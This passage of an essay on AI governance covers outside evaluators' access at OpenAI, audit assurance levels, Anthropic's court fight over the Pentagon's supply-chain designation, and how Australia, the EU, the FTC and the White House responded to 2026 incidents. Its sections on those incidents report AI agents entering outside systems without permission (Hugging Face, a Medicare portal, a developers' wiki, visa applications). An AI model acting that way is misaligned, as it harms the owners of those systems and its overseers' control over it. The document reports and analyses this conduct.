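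Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

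In October OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Both explanations could describe the same conversations. Either way, the dismissals might make other employees hesitate to tell evaluators something awkward.

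*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay is sensible for a security hole, since publishing it early would help attackers, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how the company behaved.

The agreements let outsiders judge how free the assessors were. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its assessment. But Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, given that internal agents carried out the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

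Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because OpenAI accepted them voluntarily, but says they don't meet Altman's promise. The published terms support that criticism, but they don't show that OpenAI has given up on the promise, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### What an auditor needs, and who pays

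Months before these promises, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out what a serious outside check would require. An auditor would need some combination of access to the model's internals, records of training and computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The amount of access needed depends on how confident the auditor wants to be, and the paper defines four levels of confidence, called "AI Assurance Levels".

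At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

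OpenAI's pilots seem to fall between the first two levels. Some assessors will see much that outsiders normally don't, but each has a narrow task. Transluce's review of one set of tests, for example, can't show how executives use the results. Better access would not remove every difficulty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure a result reveals much about a model outside the test setting.

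Auditors also have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for a lenient auditor. The Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA had a similar conflict. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms and wait before moving to or from a company. They also call for other ways of paying auditors and for an "auditor of auditors", like the body that oversees American accounting firms, that could withdraw accreditation.

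Transluce refused payment for its pilot, so OpenAI can't pressure it by threatening to stop paying, but OpenAI can still decide how much access Transluce gets next time. A legal right of access would limit that control more directly than a new way of paying testers.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain work if governments took the paper's advice. That is no reason to reject the proposal, but governments should also hear from people who would not do the audits.

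### The government as a customer

Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of government contracts, which a government could do even if it can't order a company to accept an audit. The US government has many contracts it could use this way. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Later that summer, the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, arranged for agencies to use ChatGPT or Claude for $1 a year. Google charged 47 cents and xAI 42 cents.

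Those prices were too low for revenue to be the motive. The companies may have wanted officials to get used to their products before the price went up. An agency that has rebuilt its work around one model will find it expensive to switch, though it could try more than one while several are nearly free.

The defence contracts were also small for companies of this size. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full value of its contract, that would have equalled about 0.25 percent of the amount Anthropic raised.

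The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic is harder to measure. Its staff were using Claude in classified systems by early 2026, and reportedly used it in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In March the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude, with a deadline of 30 September, almost seven months later. The long deadline suggests Claude was hard to replace quickly, though some of the delay may have been ordinary contract administration.

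### Anthropic and the Department of War

The two sides disagreed about what the military could use Claude for. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, wanted access for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

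In February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop its limits, and Amodei refused. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company a security risk and to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law for directing private industry. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as a necessity.

On 3 March Hegseth carried out the first threat by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let the department bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it. This went much further than cancelling a contract, because Hegseth could also make other companies stop buying from Anthropic. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has confirmed that figure.

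Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. The table draws on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
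| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it reacted to the refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation invalid, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. The Washington court did not dispute that the law in the California case required a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It held that the law in its own case had no such requirement. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it did.

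In the fourth row of the table, the two courts considered the same events and the same record but disagreed about why the government had acted. The wording of the laws can't explain that difference.

The government argued that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It showed that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. It also accepted that the department had skipped a procedure the law requires before an exclusion, but called the error harmless.

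The government's best point is that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. I find that a persuasive reason to stop buying Claude, but a much weaker reason to keep a contractor from using it, because the department could have avoided Anthropic's terms without restricting contractors. Anthropic's position also has a difficulty, because if every supplier could forbid particular lawful uses, the military would have to check a long list of private rules before acting.

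Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. According to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026), a think tank aligned with Trump opposed the request and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. Other companies may conclude that candour about risk can be used against them.

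The administration filed its opposition to a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably hear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. By early December no decision had been reported. The California injunction still stood, but so did the second designation, which National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat as binding. According to Mondaq, a contractor has no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells it to in writing.

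### A hard case for capture theory

A captured government would be unlikely to do this to one of the industry's leading companies. The dispute also reverses the usual roles, because the company wanted limits and the state rejected them.

A defender of capture theory could reasonably reply that Stigler wrote about industries, and an industry can have a great deal of influence over its regulation while one of its members is in serious trouble with the military. Rivals can also benefit from that company's losses. Eight companies signed classified-network agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026, and Anthropic was not among them. The same administration has gone to court against state AI laws and praised the industry for policing itself.

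But there is no public evidence that rivals asked for Anthropic's exclusion, and the dispute over contract terms explains it well enough. The case counts heavily against any theory that treats the state as a single captured actor, because in June one department was excluding Anthropic while the company was welcoming the president's order on AI and cybersecurity. The case is poor evidence about whether companies have captured the rules on safety testing, because Hegseth was acting as a dissatisfied customer, not a safety regulator.

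The dispute may matter more for the companies that were not involved. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If that is right, a company could now accept terms it dislikes without anyone threatening it, and outsiders could not tell from the contract that it had felt pressure.

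### China as promoter and supervisor

In China, the same rules promote and supervise AI companies. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, direct officials to give development and security equal weight. They call for shared computing power and public training data. They also require providers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion.

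Under a 2024 technical standard for assessing such a service, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The last requirement is unusual because it penalises a company for being too cautious. The state wants models to be useful to the economy as well as acceptable to censors, and a model that refused to discuss anything political would not be much use to the economy.

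Companies may have influenced these rules. The April 2023 draft required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version only requires them to take effective measures to improve that data, and it exempts models they don't offer to the public. Officials made these changes after inviting comments, but as with the EU's Code of Practice, the texts alone don't show why.

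Government testing is voluntary for American and British developers, but a Chinese developer needs government approval before it can release a model to the public. It also has little chance of getting an independent court to overrule the security authorities, whereas Anthropic won one of its two cases in the United States. The American dispute produced hundreds of pages of filings in which each side had to explain its position. When a Chinese regulator sends an application back, the company has a strong incentive to fix the model without discussing the matter publicly.

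## What governments did after the AI agent breaches of 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War involved one company and one customer. The AI agent breaches of 2026 allow a wider comparison, because several governments had to respond to the same kind of event within a few months.

An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. During 2026, several companies' agents entered outside systems without permission, mostly while the companies were training or testing them. The best-known case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases and Meta one, according to Mascellino. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

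Regulators discovered none of the main cases themselves, so governments could respond only after a company, a victim or an outsider told them. Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In Germany, four outside investigators found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made 14,666 changes to a developers' wiki, which the agents used as a noticeboard. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) dates this activity to between 11 May and 2 July.

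### The Medicare breach in Australia

An unreleased OpenAI model got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The case is unusually well documented because the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. The table combines the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) with The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

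| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | An agent researching medical spending enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | OpenAI had the records but had not reviewed them |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team notes the breach while reviewing past runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI, since nobody at the agency notices the email |
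| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check | OpenAI and the security staff |
| 15 September | The staff confirm that the portal has a weakness | OpenAI and the agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | OpenAI and the government |
| About 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breach | The public |
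| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testifies to a parliamentary inquiry | The public, from OpenAI's account |
| 23 November | The government releases the emails and texts at a senator's request | The public, from both sides' messages |

OpenAI took nearly two months to notice what its agent had done, then knew about the breach for at least four weeks without telling the Australian government. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more facts first. That would justify a short delay, but Services Australia could have started repairing the portal without the full story, and other intruders could have exploited the weakness in the meantime.

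The government was slow too. The email sat in an inbox for a day and a half, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the officials responsible for national cybersecurity. OpenAI's choice of address contributed to the delay. The company had reported a break-in by its own agent the way a member of the public might report any software flaw.

OpenAI also gave the first account of the damage, telling Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information. The agency could look for traces on its own systems, but only OpenAI could say what the agent had been trying to do. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

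Once ministers knew, the government and OpenAI both had some control over when the public found out. Government staff worried in their messages that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The public therefore wasn't told for several more days, although the agency was already securing its systems by then.

At the hearing Kwon apologised and said the company's response "was not good enough". Sam Altman had declined to appear. OpenAI told the committee it would welcome a legal duty to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which the government is considering. Such a duty would add little burden for OpenAI if it keeps its new promise to notify affected organisations immediately, but would give Australia a remedy if the company does not.

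The Australian government has set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and considered whether the breach broke Australian law. Labor ministers may also introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. According to The Straits Times, the government also wants American AI companies to invest in research in Australia, which gives it a reason to avoid a long dispute with them. Nobody had reported a penalty by the start of December.

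### The EU's duty to report, and what it covers

The EU already has the kind of reporting duty that Australia is considering. Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets precise deadlines for its signatories, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Under the Act, a malfunction is a serious incident if it leads to a death or serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Thousands of unwanted changes to a wiki do not clearly meet that definition, and neither does copying non-public statistics. A company could therefore decide in good faith that it had nothing to report.

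On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the hacking incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had also filed an incident report about the German wiki. He would not say when it had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident before the investigators exposed it.

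A larger dispute is whether the Act covers these breaches at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Some of them say it applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example.

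The wording of the exemption favours the lawyers, because it depends on what the company was doing rather than where the damage occurred. The exception for real-world testing doesn't help the Commission much either, because it refers to planned trials of a system's intended use and these break-ins were unplanned.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires providers to assess and reduce serious risks from developing their models as well as from selling them. The duty to address development risks would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A company could still answer that it becomes the provider of a model only when it puts that model on the market. Both readings are defensible, and no court has chosen between them.

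### What the Commission has asked

The Commission began sending formal requests for information in late August. (Mätzler dates the first to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.) In one set, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues.

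Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called a meeting of the Commission's scientific experts on 9 October. On their advice, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the breaches the same month. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary information insufficient.

KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received the replies on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected European companies, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessments since. It now plans formal proceedings, which Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect in December or January, but it has not found that either company broke the Act.

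Unlike the Australian inquiry, the Commission does not depend on the companies' willingness to talk. It can fine a provider that gives incorrect or misleading information and run its own evaluation of a model if the answers are inadequate. But it still has to ask the right questions, because a company's logs may contain a breach that the company has not noticed, as OpenAI's did for most of the summer.

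The correspondence could also settle the argument over scope without a court ruling. If OpenAI and Anthropic answer questions about test models without disputing the Commission's authority, other companies will find it harder to refuse later. If they dispute it, the Commission may narrow its reading to avoid losing a case. Either way, a few officials and company lawyers would decide much of what the exemption means, in letters the public can't read.

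### Federal inquiries in the United States

The FTC has no law written for AI agents. It relies on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which the privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied took seriously. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the commission had begun investigating all three organizations earlier in the year.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each is more than 50 pages long and demands records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath.

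The request for marketing material makes sense under a law against deception. If a company told customers that it kept its models under control, the FTC could check that claim against the company's own records. A case against a company that had made no such claim would be harder, though the FTC could still argue that careless testing was unfair.

METR's inclusion in the FTC investigation could leave governments with less information about attacks by AI agents. Its staff helped to produce the outside account of the Hugging Face attack, and governments have few other independent sources. Being investigated does not mean that METR is accused of wrongdoing, and the FTC may only want its records. But an evaluator that expects a subpoena may write less down or ask its lawyers to approve more of what it publishes.

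By early December the FTC had not announced any charges. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September, Axios reported. Such an inquiry can embarrass a company or lead to a bill, but Congress would have to pass the bill before anyone faced a new penalty.

### The White House Accord

President Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's preferred term for AI. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the EU's Code, did not sign the accord.

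Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. They should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and prevent the models from entering other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should oversee the work and make sure the company fixes any problems.

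Public companies already have similar arrangements for their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee. American law requires those arrangements and punishes executives who knowingly certify false accounts. The AI accord creates no penalties or legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the SEC, to head a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, together run its working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and did not discuss new laws or rules. Its recommendations are due in the first half of February 2027.

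The four layers do not require a company to tell anyone outside that its model has broken in somewhere, and Clayton's group soon had to deal with that gap. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, one in May and 19 in August. The next day, the task force said that all AI companies must report and remedy such incidents. It called this a national security obligation but specified no penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

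It is unclear how binding that demand is. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), published after the demand, describes the task force as still considering mandatory reporting requirements. Clayton did say of break-ins, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

Some of the dates set on 3 December are firmer than others. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but they will only "aim" to have a board committee meet. CNA reported no deadline for an auditor's findings. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before the auditor has examined anything.

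### A first step or a substitute for law

The best argument for the accord is speed. The companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. Agents were breaking into systems during the summer, and Congress was not close to passing a bill that would have stopped them.

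The accord also includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code. Its text mentions that lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into laws or regulations, which the White House is considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Lawmakers who did so could learn from companies' experience with auditors.

The lack of penalties may matter less than it seems, because a public promise can create legal risk. If a company falsely advertised that an independent auditor checked its models, the FTC could call the statement deceptive. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the task force's leaders. But the case would be hard to win if the company had hired an auditor and given them too little access, since the accord doesn't appear to set a minimum.

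Wang and colleagues found that companies had disclosed only patchy evidence of keeping their commitments to the Biden administration, which is one reason to doubt the new accord. The accord leaves similar room for weak compliance, because each company hires its own auditor and the government has not said what will happen if the auditor finds a serious problem and the company disagrees.

Critics can also argue that the accord makes legislation less likely. A company that opposes a binding audit rule can now say that it already has an auditor, and a president who prefers self-policing can point to the accord's six signatures. This would be a real drawback if Congress would otherwise have passed a stronger law, but nobody knows whether it would have. The accord has not stopped enforcement under older laws. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported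 the FTC's investigation one day after the signing.

On balance, the accord is a worthwhile start, because an auditor hired this month may find something before any statute could take effect. But it is a poor substitute for law on the problem Australia faced. OpenAI delayed its report because it wanted more facts. A company with a stronger reason to stay silent would need a legal duty to report, with a deadline and a penalty.

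### Comparing the responses

The table covers the four main responses. California went further than any of them when it sued OpenAI in November.

| Public body | Source of information | Legal power used | Time taken | Consequence by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government and parliament | OpenAI's email and testimony | Parliamentary inquiry | 83 days from breach to notice, then 26 days to the hearing | Apology, reviews and possible legislation in 2027 |
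| European Commission | Companies' briefings, then formal replies | Information requests under the AI Act | More than two months from first briefings to formal questions about the breaches | Proceedings planned, but no finding or fine |
| FTC | Records demanded from the companies | Consumer-protection law | About three months from the Hugging Face attack to the subpoenas | Investigation, but no charges |
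| White House and its task force | Companies' disclosures | None specified | 11 weeks from the Hugging Face attack to the accord, and one day from Anthropic's notice to the reporting demand | Voluntary deadlines and a reporting demand without stated penalties |

The White House acted quickly partly because a statement or an accord needs no legal procedure. The Commission and the FTC took longer to put formal questions to the companies, but they can punish a company that lies in its answers.

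Responsive regulation fits the Commission best. Officials talked to the companies in July, sent formal requests when the information the companies volunteered fell short, and then planned proceedings. They also sent formal requests to companies that had stayed out of the informal dialogues. But the Commission's powers did not begin until 2 August, so an office that wanted to punish the companies from the start could have followed much the same sequence.

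The Australian case resembles information capture, although OpenAI withheld information instead of sending too much. Wagner's theory is about influencing rules, and little suggests that OpenAI delayed its email to do this. Sending it to a public inbox looks more like routine or disorganisation. The case is better evidence that a government can depend on a company for facts even when the company isn't trying to influence it.

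Stigler would see the accord as something an industry might seek, since the companies helped to settle its terms and face no fines. But a responsive regulator would also begin with promises. Edelman's theory fits too if officials later accept the companies' internal standards as proof of safety. If a company misses the January deadline, a responsive regulator would apply more pressure, while a captured one would find a reason to extend the date.

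The FTC's subpoenas are harder to explain as regulatory capture, because they burden two leading companies. But an agency under public pressure might open an investigation and later drop it, so the subpoenas alone don't show that the FTC will enforce the law firmly.

One episode isn't enough to choose between these theories, partly because the governments differed in too many ways. Australia had no rule requiring AI incidents to be reported, depended on OpenAI for much of its information and wanted American investment. Any of these could explain why its response has been mild so far. The responses were also not independent, since officials in each place could read about the others' inquiries and the companies' apologies. A government might have asked tougher questions in October because of what it had learned from the Australian case, whatever its usual relationship with the industry.

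## Why there is little research on AI companies and the state

Academics have written a great deal about "AI governance" but neglect the dealings between AI companies and governments. Many of them use the phrase to mean something else. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,178 papers by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and defined governance research as technical work on making AI safe and reliable. That definition would include a paper on how to stop a chatbot inventing medical advice, but not a study of how the EU's AI Office questions OpenAI.

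### What reviews of the literature found

Batool, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *Responsible AI Governance*, used a broader definition that includes laws and policies. They selected 61 academic articles from 2013 to 2023. The guidelines they followed focus on empirical studies, but they found so few that they included other kinds. Only 19 of the 61 (31 percent) were empirical, even counting case studies, surveys and workshops. The other 42 mostly discussed existing literature. Twenty of the 61 focused on how to govern AI and neglected who should govern it.

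The 31 percent figure is rough, because it depends partly on which articles the reviewers included. They searched for "AI" and "governance", which could miss articles on lobbying or enforcement that didn't use "governance" or a similar term. But the figure probably overstates how much research there is on companies and the state. The largest group of proposals in the 61 articles concerned what an organisation should do internally, so the share of articles that observed a government dealing with a frontier company must be much smaller.

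Later reviews give a similar impression. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), a review of other reviews, found a critical need for empirical tests of the practices that scholars recommend. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which covers research on AI agents, classes several of the papers it reviews as conceptual or theoretical. It also left out 33 papers and reports that had not been formally peer reviewed. That is a normal precaution, but in a field this young it may exclude some of the newest evidence.

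The number of empirical studies matters less than what they observed. Researchers know a fair amount about companies' public lobbying positions, published safety frameworks and the frustrations of their ethics teams (Deng and colleagues found 161 studies of industry practice). They have seen very little of regulators at work, private negotiations or enforcement decisions. New York State's auditors, not academics, wrote the most revealing account of an AI regulator's daily work, which concerns New York City's hiring-algorithm law.

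Even a drastic government decision can leave outsiders with little to study. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. The department later let certain organisations use one of the models but did not publish the list, and it withdrew the controls on 30 June. These details come from *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement by a lawyer at the non-profit Protect Democracy. A researcher would want to know what the department feared, whom it consulted and how it chose the organisations.

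So the claim that research is thin holds for the dealings between companies and officials, but not for the companies' public conduct.

### Secrecy

Protect Democracy went to court to get the seven-page framework for the voluntary pre-release reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026. On 3 August the White House told reporters that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained or who had agreed to it. Four days later Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. By 1 September none had produced any records, and two had not acknowledged the request, according to El-Mallawany.

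Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. One is the framework itself. Another is a draft executive order on AI security dated 24 May, presumably an early version of the one Trump signed nine days later. Comparing the two would show what changed in the final days.

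The exemptions that officials cited for the framework include one that protects classified information. But El-Mallawany says the White House had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it since, or the earlier remark may have been wrong. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations from the left and the right jointly asked for its release in September.

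Test results are also becoming harder to see. The White House has ordered CAISI, the federal AI-testing unit, to stop publishing model evaluations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Standing (2026). CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). A sociologist without a security clearance can't observe that testing, regardless of what the agreements say about confidentiality.

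The British government is not much more open about testing. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the AI Security Institute their latest models before release. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders learned from Semafor's reporting in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

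British information requests do sometimes work, though. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) describes how a consultancy's request got the government to admit that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had run no trials under a much-publicised agreement with OpenAI, seven months after it was signed. In reply to another request, DSIT listed briefings and notes from the then technology secretary Peter Kyle's meetings with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nick Clegg, who was then at Meta. In its *Response* (2024), DSIT answered some questions about the guests and budget for an invitation-only conference on safety frameworks within a week.

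These requests asked for specific things. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport gave nothing to someone who asked for all its current and former agreements with a list of technology companies, because the search would have cost too much (*FOI2025/08916*, 2025). Researchers could probably learn more about ministers' meetings than they have so far by asking narrow questions.

Some of the secrecy is justified. The AI Security Institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. If the institute had to give this material to anyone who asked, companies would stop sharing it, and attackers could use it. These are weaker reasons for hiding which companies have joined a framework or what they promised.

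Employees' contracts also limit what they can tell researchers. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise. Employees still have ordinary duties of confidentiality, however. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but it does not protect those who describe a routine negotiation to a researcher.

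### New laws and few companies

The AI Office had no power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, so nobody could have studied their enforcement before then. The literature reviews all stop before that date. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (2026), which covers publications from 2020 to 2025, calls research on AI regulation and compliance "still relatively new". If a review finds no studies of enforcement in those years, this is mostly because there was no enforcement to study.

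Court decisions are only starting to accumulate. In March 2026 a judge refused xAI's request to stop California from enforcing a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The judge found that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. Edelman and her colleagues used 1,024 opinions from 35 years to measure how judges treated employers' anti-discrimination policies. A similar study of AI law is decades away unless companies start suing much more often.

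*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a forum post, proposes that researchers stop counting rules and measure what regulators achieve, for example by how quickly they investigate and how often they act. This is a good idea, but it is too early to apply it to the AI Office's rules on frontier models, because no enforcement case under them had been completed at the start of December.

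The small number of companies also rules out most statistical designs, and more time will not solve that problem. But it doesn't explain why so few people have done detailed case studies. A small industry makes some case-study work easier, because a researcher could interview people from every important company.

### Money, careers and academic habits

Companies dominate funding and hiring in AI research. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) collects figures on both from other studies. The US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. About 70 percent of people with new PhDs in AI now go to industry, compared with about 20 percent two decades ago. Companies also fund many researchers who stay in academia. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that, among computer scientists at four leading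 universities whose funding could be traced, more than half had received money from big technology companies.

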